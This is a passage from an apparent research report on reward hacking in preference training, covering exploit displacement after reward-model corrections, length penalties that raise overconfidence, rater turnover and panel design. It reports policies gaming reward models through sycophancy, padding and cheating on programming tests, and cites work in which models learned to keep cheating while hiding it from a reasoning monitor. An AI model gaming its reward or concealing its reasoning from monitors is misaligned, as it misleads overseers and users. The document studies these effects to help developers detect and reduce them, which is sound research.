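Continuous updating can also ruin a reward model. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning problems, with a reward model that scored partial solutions and a program that checked the final answers. When they updated the reward model on the policy's latest attempts without further precautions, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a fixed reward model.

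They identify imbalance as the cause. On easy problems nearly every recent attempt is correct, so the reward model can do well by approving everything and stops learning to tell good attempts from bad. They corrected this by giving rare outcomes more weight. If 90% of attempts at a problem are correct, each correct attempt has a weight of 0.1 and each incorrect one a weight of 0.9, so the two groups count equally. They also adjusted the approval threshold to each problem's difficulty. Either change alone stabilised training, and using both worked best.

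The collapse did not occur in every case. With a 600-million-parameter Qwen model, the policy averaged 15.4% on five sets of mathematics problems without the precautions and 16.7% with them. Human comparisons also can't become lopsided in the way these labels can, because each pair has one winner and one loser. But if 95% of responses in the latest batch contain an exploit, both responses contain it in about nine pairs in ten, and those comparisons don't show how raters judge it. A reward model updated only on that batch therefore gets little evidence that raters now reject the exploit.

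Mixing older pairs into each update would restore some variety and help the model retain what it learned earlier. It would also bring back the labels from when raters still approved of the exploit, unless the developer first relabels or removes those pairs.

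## Whether adapted raters push the policy toward exploits they have not seen

Once the reward model reflects raters' changed judgement and stops rewarding an exploit, the policy produces fewer responses that contain it and more of all other kinds. Some of these other responses can contain different exploits, an effect called displacement. A simple calculation suggests that the policy usually still becomes more honest, but that the improvement can be small when many exploits remain.

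### Where the probability goes

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the policy π maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sums run over all possible responses. The best policy turns out to be

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for R(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

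β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So training that fully optimises the objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results.

Suppose the starting model gives honest answers 90% of the time and uses each of two exploits, A and B, 5% of the time. Honest answers have a reward of 0, A has 3β and B has 2β. Multiplying each starting probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.90 for honest answers, 0.05 × e³ ≈ 1.00 for A and 0.05 × e² ≈ 0.37 for B. Dividing each product by their total, 2.27, gives the optimal policy's probabilities. Raters then turn against A, and its reward falls to −β.

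| Response | Starting share | Reward before | Optimum before | Reward after | Optimum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 0 | 40% | 0 | 70% |
| Exploit A | 5% | 3β | 44% | −β | 1% |
| Exploit B | 5% | 2β | 16% | 2β | 29% |

B's probability grows by a factor of 1.77 although its reward has not changed, so displacement does occur. But the total probability of exploits falls from 60% to 30%, because about 71% of the probability that A loses goes to honest answers. Under the formula, the ratio between two responses' probabilities depends only on their own starting probabilities and rewards, so B stays at about 0.41 times the honest share and both grow by the same factor.

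In this model, penalizing one exploit always raises the honest share. This depends on the penalty not changing the other rewards and on each round restarting from the original model. Without the restarts, exploits can accumulate over rounds.

### When many exploits remain

The gain shrinks when the policy has more alternatives. Suppose ten exploits share the starting 10% equally, each has a reward of 3β, and raters turn against them one by one, lowering each reward to −β.

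| Exploits that raters penalise | All exploits together | Each exploit that still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 67% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 61% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 48% | 11.6% |
| 9 | 21% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 4% | none left |

The first correction lowers the total share of answers that use an exploit by about 2 percentage points, and the last lowers it by about 17. Raters have to penalise six of the ten exploits before honest answers are in the majority. Learning to recognise a single exploit therefore improves the policy very little, even if every rater learns it and the labels arrive at once. It improves the policy much more when raters already penalise most of the other exploits.

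### What a policy does after each correction

A real policy can have at least this many exploits. The counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, in which most replies came to open with "Okay", also tested a method called Dynalize that adds penalties for exploits during training. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their reward-model scores. It looks for bad habits in the higher-scoring ones and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and the method deducts half a point for each match. A penalty is dropped once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

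Over 200 steps it wrote 20 different penalties for counselling and 15 for creative writing. When the policy was trained on the reward model alone, without these penalties, nearly all of its stories contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. More than 90% of its counselling replies had at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply had more than four.

The penalties worked quickly on rare habits, some of which disappeared within a few steps. The most common habits fell sharply but continued at low rates. The "Okay" opening grew as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty explicitly targeted it, so even a system that checks for exploits every five steps lags behind the policy.

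Some evidence suggests that the policy replaced penalised behaviours with similar ones. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or a technique works, and they entered the list at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. A separate check was supposed to reject any new penalty that an active one already covered. The policy may have found versions of the habit that the earlier wording missed, though the language model may have described one habit several times.

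Any shift toward new exploits did not cancel the benefit of the penalties. On MindEval, a benchmark that rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, the policy trained with penalties averaged 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39 for the policy trained with the reward model alone. Two other language models that rated the same conversations also gave the policy trained with penalties higher ratings. In creative writing, that policy scored 60.8 out of 100, compared with 56.0.

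Baldo and colleagues then tried correcting the reward model itself, which is closer to what happens when adapted raters supply new comparisons. They made about 15,000 new pairs and added them to about 30,000 original ones. In each new pair, the rejected response had at least one of the known habits and the preferred response had none. A policy trained on the new reward model exploited it too. Its MindEval score rose and then fell, while its reward-model score kept rising.

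Most of the 15 habits that Dynalize found in a run with the new reward model differed from the original 20. Some of the original habits returned, such as asking several questions at once and explaining the clinical rationale at length. One new habit was closing a conversation with a curt reply such as "Night." Many of the original exploits had made replies longer, so the added pairs may have taught the reward model to score short replies too highly.

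The comparison has no proper control, so it does not establish displacement, although the result looks like it. A second run with the original reward model might also have produced a different list, because training is random and a language model wrote the descriptions. When the researchers used the original reward model to train on whole conversations, the list overlapped only partly with the first. They would have needed several runs with each reward model to attribute the new habits to the correction.

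### When penalising one feature makes another pay

In the three-way example, B grows only because A has left room for it. A correction can also make another exploit more profitable.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show this with a length penalty. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They tried λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each value.

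At its strongest setting, the penalty shortened responses as intended, to an average of 170 tokens compared with 204 without it. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have seen shorter answers and no drop in accuracy.

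Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels when λ was 0, so reinforcement learning alone was not responsible. A likely cause is that hedging makes answers longer. If a hedge such as "I'm not certain, but it may have been" takes ten tokens, the answer loses 0.8 points when λ is 8. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty adds to the advantage those answers already had.

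However, the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy. Some of the loss may come directly from the shorter answers, which leave less room to work towards the right one. The experiment shows that the penalty led to both changes, but not that one caused the other.

It is also hard to predict which exploit will benefit. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom others on the site had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training runs, the model did not become significantly more likely to abandon its answers under pressure, although the difference in length suggested that a length penalty might favour sycophancy.

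Neither this study nor the one by Baldo and colleagues used human raters who adapt. In one, engineers chose a fixed penalty, and in the other, language models wrote the penalties. Both show how a policy reacts when a feature stops increasing its reward, but not whether people who learn to reject that feature would also judge whatever feature replaces it differently.

### Why a fixed test cannot reveal displacement

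Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. In the three-way example, this check would show that the reward model now scores A below honest answers but still scores B above them. It wouldn't measure how often the policy will write B, because that also depends on the starting model.

The next table keeps all the rewards and A's starting share of 5%, and changes only B's starting share.

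| B's starting share | B before the correction | B after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 16% | 29% |
| 30% | 57% | 77% |

The test results are identical in all three rows, but B is negligible in the first and dominates the policy in the last. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this by constructing four cases that have the same rewards and test data and differ only in the starting model. In the first case, the correction succeeds. In the second, it succeeds but increases a different exploit. In the third, it increases another exploit and lowers true quality, and in the fourth, it lowers true quality without increasing any other exploit. No score computed from the test data can distinguish these cases, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the test.

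Tests that record only which response wins also do not measure the size of each reward difference, which affects the policy. Doubling all the rewards would leave every winner unchanged but would raise B's share after the correction from 29% to 75%.

Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method for removing length bias from reward models. On a pooled set of responses, the method cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction. When one of the corrected models picked the best of several answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

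To check for displacement, the developer needs to train or select with the reward model before and after the correction, then compare the resulting responses on true quality and on other features that might have become more common. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with all of this evidence. Studies of twelve of the methods reported better responses but did not track enough other features to rule out displacement.

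A standard test can miss differences between reward models that affect what policies learn. The original counselling reward model agreed with 78.5% of the test preferences and the retrained one with 78.6%, but policies trained against the two models learned mostly different habits.

### Selection for exploits that are hard to notice

Displacement is more worrying if the replacement is harder for raters to see, and we should expect it to be, because exploits win more often when raters miss them. Suppose, as in the example of pooled labels, that an exploit wins 70% of otherwise even comparisons when the rater misses it and 30% when the rater notices it. An exploit that raters notice 90% of the time wins 34% of these comparisons, so its fitted reward is −0.66. One that they notice 10% of the time wins 66%, for a reward of +0.66. If both start out equally common and β is 0.5, the second ends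 up about 14 times as common as the first. This can happen without the policy having any intention to deceive, since training favours whatever wins.

Before raters adapt, they may reward obvious and subtle exploits equally, but afterward they reward only the subtle ones. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a programming experiment, where preference training removed the errors that evaluators looked for first, but the programs were still wrong.

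*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews further evidence of this kind. In one experiment on coding agents, a language model that monitored the agents' written reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only their actions. When training also penalised what the monitor caught, models could learn to keep cheating without revealing it in their reasoning. Other work in the review suggests that a strong model supervised by a weak one may sacrifice whatever the supervisor can't judge while behaving well on the rest.

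The monitor judged responses during training, so the pressure to evade it was direct. Human raters judge a small sample, and their changed judgements reach the policy late and diluted. The pressure to find tricks that raters miss should therefore be weaker than the pressure to evade the monitor, though it acts in the same direction.

Subtle exploits may also be rare at first. A false quotation that survives a check against the passage is harder to write than a compliment, and the formula multiplies its reward by a small starting probability. In the last table, an exploit that began at 0.1% stayed below 1% even though it earned a high reward. This protection weakens as models become more capable, because they can write convincing falsehoods more easily.

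### Whether scepticism spreads to other exploits

All these calculations assume that raters who start penalizing A still judge B as before. If learning about A makes them even slightly more suspicious of B, displacement can disappear.

In the three-way example, A's reward falls by 4β. B's share stops growing if its own reward falls by about 0.73β, less than a fifth as much. If B's reward falls by a full β, its share ends at 13%, below the 16% it had before the raters adapted. For this to happen, raters must become more suspicious of B than of honest answers, because lowering every answer's reward equally leaves the shares unchanged.

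The evidence on detecting machine-written text suggests that detection skills carry over to new cases for only some people. The most relevant experiments on reward hacking use neural networks in place of people.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other. A "Hacker" learned to exploit a fixed reward model, and an "Auditor" learned to recognise those exploits from the reward model's internal activity. They then trained an ordinary policy, reducing the reward for any response that the Auditor classified as an exploit.

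The researchers tested each Auditor on kinds of exploit it had not been trained on, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Auditors trained on sycophancy or on excessive length recognised the other kind fairly well, at 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from cheating on programming tests was weak, at 0.55 to 0.62. The effect on training followed the same pattern. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut the average response from 347 tokens to 178, and one trained only on length cut the sycophancy rate from 72% to 42%.

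If human raters are similar to the Auditor, a rater who has learned to distrust flattery may also become wary of padding, but is less likely to notice a program written to pass only the visible tests. The analogy is loose because the Auditor had access to the reward model's internal activity, where related exploits may look more alike than they do to a reader.

A Hacker trained only to cheat on programming tests also became more sycophantic. Its sycophancy rate rose from 36% to 59%, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy, and it rose faster once cheating on the tests had reached its limit. A policy may therefore already be using a second exploit by the time raters start penalizing the first.

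There is less reason to expect scepticism to spread to unseen exploits if the raters' new judgements have to pass through an ordinary reward model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs that matched a good answer with one containing a single flaw from one of 13 categories. The models' accuracy varied greatly by category. One model chose the good answer in only 21% of pairs where the flawed answer had lost its caveats, but in every pair for one kind of faulty reasoning.

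Liu and colleagues then edited each reward model to remove its response to three or four categories of flaw. Accuracy on those categories rose by 21 percentage points on average, while accuracy on the others barely changed. A correction aimed at A can thus leave B's reward unchanged, as the three-way example assumes. Liu and colleagues tested only fixed pairs and trained no policies, so they could not observe whether training would make the uncorrected flaws more common.

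Scepticism would therefore have to spread among the raters themselves and appear in their comparisons. If the raters begin to reject B as well, the reward model can learn from those pairs to penalise it.

### Whether the remaining exploits pay less

A policy under strong optimisation should tend to use the exploits with the highest reward first, so the ones that remain after a correction may have lower rewards. If B's reward were 0.1β instead of 2β, its share would be only 6% after raters turned against A.

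The best measurements come from rubric-based grading. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, had a model write medical tasks and a rubric for each. An adversary then wrote an answer that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible, and the same model wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer did not outscore the adversary's by at least 0.2 points, the system revised the rubric and let the adversary try again, up to twice.

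After the first repair, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). But across the repairs that the system adopted, the exploit's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01, and the honest answer moved ahead on a third of the tasks.

Part of this improvement is built into the procedure, because the system adopted a repair only if the adversary's next attempt had a smaller lead. Some repairs must have passed this test by luck, so the true average reduction in the lead was probably smaller than the measured one. The repairs still had some value in training, since a nine-billion-parameter policy scored 0.533 on a benchmark of clinical tasks with the adversary in the system and 0.506 without it.

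There is usually another exploit (84%), but the policy gains little by switching to it (0.01). A developer needs both figures, because the first alone would suggest that correction is hopeless.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. Human judges confirmed that between 79% and 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models had worked. The weaknesses differed from model to model. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

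The researchers added about 1,000 of these bad responses to the training data as rejected examples, trained a new reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the improved reward model kept getting better for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training.

This is good evidence that the exploits the attack could find eventually run out. But the attack relied on disagreement between two reward models, so it would miss any response that both scored too highly, such as flattery that the raters behind both models liked. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that reward-model exploits run out than that rater exploits do.

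Beigi and colleagues are less optimistic about retraining. They fitted a new reward model to the Hacker's exploits and compared it with live filtering by the Auditor. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the sycophancy rate was 68% with ordinary training, 43% with the retrained reward model, and 36% with the Auditor. The rates of cheating on programming tests were 57%, 32%, and 18%, respectively. Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's advantage to the policy eventually learning to evade a one-time correction. The Auditor may also have been the better detector, and the final rates alone fit either explanation. Still, the one-time correction removed over a third of the sycophancy and more than 40% of the cheating.

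### Whether the replacement does more harm

Having fewer exploits overall is an improvement only if the new ones are not much more harmful. In the three-way example, A falls by about 43 percentage points and B rises by about 12. If the harm from each exploit is proportional to how often it occurs, the correction does more harm than good only if B is more than 3.4 times as harmful as A.

Many exploits are mild. Baldo and colleagues point out that opening with "Okay" is harmless in a single reply and becomes a problem when the policy does it in most of its replies. For such habits, displacement may help. Ten openings, each used in 6% of replies, would bother readers less than one opening used in 60%, although the total is the same.

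The length penalty is an example in the other direction. A confident wrong answer can lead to a bad decision, which is worse than the few seconds a reader loses to a response that is 34 tokens too long. If raters started marking down long answers and the policy changed as it did in that experiment, the correction could easily make the model worse overall.

Raters also notice some harms sooner than others. Repetition and padding are irritating to read, so raters are likely to adapt to them early. The harm from an invented statistic usually comes later, outside the rating task. Adaptation may therefore remove the mildest exploits first and give the policy more opportunity to learn those whose harm is delayed.

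### How to tell the cases apart

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would take two similar groups of raters and use feedback to teach one group to recognise exploit A. Before training any policy, they would show both groups pairs in which one response contains exploit B. If the trained group rejects B more often than the other group, and is no harsher on good responses, its scepticism has extended from A to B.

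They would then fit a reward model to each group's comparisons and train policies from the same starting model to the same KL divergence, since longer optimisation tends to produce more exploits regardless of who rated the comparisons. Independent checkers with answer keys and plenty of time would count the exploits in the trained policies. With the numbers from the three-way example, the results would differ as follows.

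| What happened | Trained raters' judgement of B | B's share, compared with 16% before | Ratio of B to honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B filled the room that A left | Unchanged | 29% | Unchanged at 0.41 |
| The penalty on A made B more profitable | Unchanged | Above 29% | Higher |
| Scepticism spread to B | Harsher | Below 29%, and below 16% if strong | Lower |

The ratio in the last column is more informative than B's share. A developer who sees B rise from 16% to 29% might conclude that the correction backfired, even though honest answers have grown by the same factor.

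Another test is needed to show whether rater adaptation selects for subtle exploits. The checkers would choose responses from both policies that they know contain exploits, and new raters would judge them. If the new raters miss a larger share of the exploits from the policy trained on adapted raters' comparisons, adaptation has favoured exploits that are harder to see.

Each condition would need several training runs to measure how much the exploits vary by chance. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend using at least two starting models, because the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but warn that this can rule out displacement only onto the features tracked. An open-ended search like the one in Dynalize would widen the list, but the language model that runs the search may miss the same subtle exploits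 as the raters.

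## What rater turnover and rotation change

A rater who has learned to recognise an exploit can correct the policy only while still labelling its responses. Raters may stop labelling them because of turnover, in which raters leave and others replace them, or rotation, in which a developer deliberately moves raters between tasks or models and may later bring them back. When turnover is high, the reward model may never penalise the exploit because too few of the current raters have learned to reject it, even though everyone who stays long enough does.

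### Who does the labelling, and for how long

Early projects relied on few people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of their data, and they kept working only with people from this group.

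Work is similarly concentrated on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped*, counted 80,000 to 85,000 active US workers a year from 2016 to 2018. More than half were new each year, yet the most active 5.7% completed 42.2% of the tasks. So a platform can replace half its workers in a year while veterans still do much of the work.

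Today's rater pools are larger and less stable. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One writer joined a Mercor project of several hundred people that paused two days later and never resumed. Mercor soon offered her a different job, evaluating chatbot conversations, and the introductory call came 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

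*Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI to Do* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Mercor hired tens of thousands of contractors in 2025, suddenly dismissed thousands, and then rehired them for a similar project at lower pay. A contractor described in bianet's *Humans in the machine* saw a project's workforce triple while the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task.

None of these accounts gives a weekly departure rate, and much of the work they describe is writing prompts and rubrics rather than comparing responses. But they suggest that a rater pool can disappear or triple in size quickly, which an average rate would not show.

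### The adapted share of a pool

Let S be the share of raters who have adapted to an exploit. Each week, a fraction a of the unadapted raters adapt, a fraction d of all raters leave, and unadapted newcomers replace them. The share then changes by

a(1 − S) − dS

per week. The first term counts raters who learn, and the second counts adapted raters who leave. The two balance when

S = a / (a + d)

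If a is 0.25 and d is 0.10, raters take four weeks to adapt on average and stay for ten, and the share of adapted raters settles at 71%. If they stay for only four weeks, it settles at 50%.

Some newcomers may already recognise the exploit from another project. If their share is n, they add dn adapted raters a week, and the balance becomes

S = (a + dn) / (a + d)

The table keeps *a* at 0.25. Its last column uses the earlier example, in which unadapted raters choose the exploit in 70% of otherwise even pairs and adapted raters in 30%.

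| Raters leaving each week | Newcomers already adapted | Steady adapted share | Exploit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 93% | 33% |
| 10% | 0% | 71% | 41% |
| 25% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 40% | 70% | 42% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% | 57% |

In this example, the reward model penalises the exploit only if more than half the labels come from adapted raters. If all newcomers arrive unadapted, raters must therefore adapt faster than they leave (a > d). Otherwise the lag never ends, even if the developer discards every old label.

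Turnover also makes old labels harder to outweigh. In the weekly example with ten batches of outdated labels, the pooled reward model began to penalise the exploit after batch 21. If only 71% of the labels in each later batch came from adapted raters, the penalty would begin after batch 34.

The formula somewhat overstates the share of adapted raters, because it counts some as adapting in their first days. If every rater took exactly four weeks to adapt, the share would be e^(−4d), which is 67% at d = 0.10 and 37% at d = 0.25.

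When unadapted raters leave, other unadapted people replace them, so the balance doesn't change. If adapted and unadapted raters leave at different rates, only the adapted raters' rate belongs in the formula. Halving that rate from 25% to 12.5% raises the share of adapted raters from 50% to 67%, so a developer with a limited retention budget should spend it on raters who have already learned to recognise exploits.

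Training new raters can work as well as reducing turnover. At 25% turnover, teaching 40% of new raters to recognise the exploit before they start has the same effect as cutting turnover to about 11%. But this works only for exploits the developer already knows about.

The reward model learns from labels, so raters who label more have more influence on it. If half the raters have adapted and each of them labels three times as many pairs as an unadapted rater, adapted raters produce 75% of the labels. When a few raters do most of the labeling and those raters stay, head-count turnover overstates how much the source of the labels has changed.

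A sudden expansion has the opposite effect. If a pool with an adapted share of 71% triples in size and none of the new raters have adapted, the share falls to 24%, and the exploit wins 60% of the usable pairs again. With a at 0.25 and d at 0.10, the adapted share takes a little over two weeks to climb back above half. Recovery could be slower if raters had less time per task to check what they read.

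### What experienced participants learn

The case for keeping raters is that they retain what they have learned. Research on people who take part in many psychology studies suggests that such participants retain what they learn, but that it can be narrow.

In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015), Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues had people complete the same 12 tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. Many such tasks test whether an irrelevant change in wording shifts people's answers, much as an exploit shifts a rater's choice. The average effect fell from 0.82 to 0.63 standard deviations the second time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*. If an exploit's advantage shrank by the same proportion, the exploit would win 66% of otherwise even pairs instead of 70%, so one earlier encounter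 might help raters only a little.

The drop was largest for people who saw the other version of the task the second time. Seeing both versions may have made the manipulation easier to spot, although the researchers had no direct evidence of the cause. Rotation could help raters in the same way, because someone who moves from a flattering model to a plainer one sees what responses look like without the flattery.

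The learning seems to depend on having seen the particular task before. Robinson and colleagues compared ordinary Mechanical Turk workers with people who had completed fewer than 50 tasks. In the trolley problem, the share of inexperienced workers willing to sacrifice one person to save five was 74 percentage points higher when they could divert the trolley than when they had to push a bystander in front of it. The difference was 48 points in the ordinary sample. Two other well-known effects did not differ significantly between the groups. About 64% of the ordinary sample had seen the standard trolley problem before, compared with 32% and 6% for the other two tasks. The groups also differed in politics and religion, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference in the trolley results.

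Experience can also teach people a wrong rule. In a popular puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though most people first think it costs ten. Woike (2019), in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, gave some Mechanical Turk workers a version in which the bat simply costs a dollar, so ten cents is correct. In that version, 13.3% answered five cents, and they had completed far more tasks than those who answered correctly. When Woike kept the original puzzle but changed the prices, experience was no longer significantly linked to correct answers.

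Long exposure doesn't guarantee learning either. Woike describes an experiment in which 62 people worked through 110 problems, including 50 versions of this puzzle. Of the 48 who did not answer correctly from the start, only 10 improved. Developers should therefore test whether veteran raters have adapted rather than assume it from their months of service.

### What exam raters show about drift

Exam boards have long worried that examiners' standards change over time, but this is hard to measure because candidates change too. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, solved this problem by mixing recorded performances into a medical school's practical exam. Different examiners saw the same recording early or late in their session. On a scale from 6 to 27, the recordings averaged 19.9 when seen early and 18.6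 when seen late, so the examiners had become stricter.

The full set of exam scores showed no such trend, so the change would have gone unnoticed without the repeated recordings. Examiners had become more lenient in one earlier exam study and stricter in another. Even where drift exists, it may not matter much. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that the total effect of drift in a large school testing programme was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

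A general change in strictness would cancel out in comparisons, so the useful lesson for preference training is the method of giving raters the same items at different times.

Raters who work together may also become more alike. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) followed essay raters through five successive periods and found that their severity drifted towards the group average. If the same happened with preference labels, a rater who distrusted an exploit early could return to the majority view without leaving the pool.

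### Reasons to rotate

Rotation reduces fatigue and also limits how closely a policy is fitted to the tastes of a few people. OpenAI tested for this kind of fitting by dividing its InstructGPT labellers into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small gap suggests that the reward models had learned mostly shared preferences, but it does not rule out a weakness that all five groups share.

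Raters' personal habits may grow with experience. *OSCE rater cognition*, an interview study of clinical examiners, found that less experienced examiners kept closely to the instructions, while experienced ones had developed their own ideas of what showed real ability and were comfortable bending the rules. In preference training, this could help if a veteran rejects an exploit that the guidelines don't mention, or harm if the veteran rewards a style that nobody else likes.

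*PrefMoE* (2026) compared pools of 10 to 100 annotators on simulated control tasks while holding the total number of comparisons constant. Several reward models got worse as the pool grew because the labels reflected more conflicting standards. The paper's own design, which combines several specialised submodels, was almost unaffected. A developer who rotates raters through a project may therefore need more labels or a different reward model design to get equally good results.

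Rotation preserves raters' skill only if they meet similar exploits in their next project. A rater who has learned to distrust padding in one chatbot will probably encounter it in another, and then counts towards n in the formula. If the same rater instead spends six months checking code, the policy may be using other exploits by the time they return to chat responses.

### Three ways to build a panel

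A developer can keep the same raters, mix veterans with newcomers, or add a held-out panel whose labels never enter training. Suppose again that a quarter of the unadapted raters adapt each week, and that the stable panel loses 2% of its members a week. The mixed panel gets half its labels from a group that also loses 2% a week and half from a group that loses 25%.

| Design | Training labels from adapted raters | Main advantage | Main weakness |
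|---|---|---|---|
| Stable panel | 93% | Corrects known exploits soonest | Shared blind spots and habits go unchallenged |
| Mixed panel | 71% | Allows comparison of veterans with newcomers | Newcomers weaken the correction |
| Held-out panel | Depends on the training panel | Gives a check that the policy was not trained on | Adds cost but no training labels |

A stable panel is best when the developer mainly wants to remove exploits that raters can learn to see. But a policy trained on one group's approval will tend to learn exploits that the group misses and therefore can't report. In a mixed panel, newcomers may reward known exploits, so a developer could give their labels less weight on pairs that involve one.

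For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a held-out panel from the same vendors as the training labellers to evaluate the models without producing any training data. The panel's preferences were similar to those of the training labellers, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned the habits of 40 people. But people from the same vendors may well share the same weaknesses, so it would be better to recruit some evaluators elsewhere.

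Finding inexperienced people takes deliberate effort. When Robinson and colleagues opened a study to everyone on Mechanical Turk, 97% of the participants they could check had completed more than 100 tasks, and 63% had completed at least 5,000. They reached newcomers only by capping how many tasks a participant could have already completed. These newcomers passed the attention checks about as often as the ordinary sample and took 40% longer to finish the survey, so they were not careless.

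A held-out panel can lose its independence because its members also see the policy's responses and may adapt to them. If the developer tests ten versions of a model and releases the one the panel likes best, that choice also lets the panel's weaknesses influence the policy. Replacing some members regularly and using the panel sparingly would reduce both problems.

Two held-out groups may be useful. Newcomers can show how many ordinary users an exploit would still persuade, while trained checkers can determine whether the response actually contains the exploit.

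### When veterans and newcomers disagree

Suppose veterans choose the response with a suspected exploit in 35% of pairs and newcomers choose it in 65%. Part of the 30-point gap may be unrelated to the exploit, so both groups should also judge control pairs, as with relabelling.

Any remaining gap could still be due to selection, if people who dislike the exploit are more likely to stay. *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment* found that teachers with the most rating experience were the strictest and those with none were the most lenient. The study compared different people, so it can't show whether experience had made anyone stricter. To separate learning from selection, a developer would need to test the same raters in their first week and again two months later.

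Screening can also remove the raters who adapt first. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) raises the question of whether developers should drop an annotator who gives too many unexpected answers. With a fifth of raters adapted, an adapted rater in the 70-to-30 example would agree with a randomly chosen colleague on 45% of the exploit pairs, compared with 55% for an unadapted rater. If such pairs made up a tenth of the work, overall agreement would differ by only one percentage point, too little to get someone dropped. The risk is greater with test questions whose official answers favour the exploit, because an adapted rater would fail them repeatedly.

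Disagreement between veterans and newer raters also doesn't show which group is right, because veterans may have become suspicious of good responses as well as bad ones. In Woike's simplified puzzle, the less experienced people were correct more often.

Agreement between new and experienced raters is harder to interpret than disagreement. If both groups choose a kind of response 68% of the time, those responses may be better, or they may contain an exploit that neither group has noticed. Newcomers also arrive with habits formed elsewhere, as the stricter newcomers on Chatbot Arena did, so they don't provide a constant baseline.

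An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points between rater groups, around an even split, requires roughly 1,600 usable pairs per group. If only 4% of ordinary pairs are usable, each group would have to judge about 40,000 of them, so the developer should select the pairs in advance.

### Tracking each rater's reliability

With enough repeated tests, a developer can follow individual raters instead of comparing groups. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, does this for exam scores by treating each rater's severity as a value that changes gradually:

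βᵣₜ ~ N(βᵣ,ₜ₋₁, σᵣ)

The severity of rater r in period t, βᵣₜ, follows a normal distribution centred on the rater's severity in the previous period, with a spread of σᵣ. The spread is close to zero for a stable rater and larger for one whose standards drift. Using the previous period's estimate makes the current one more accurate when data are scarce.

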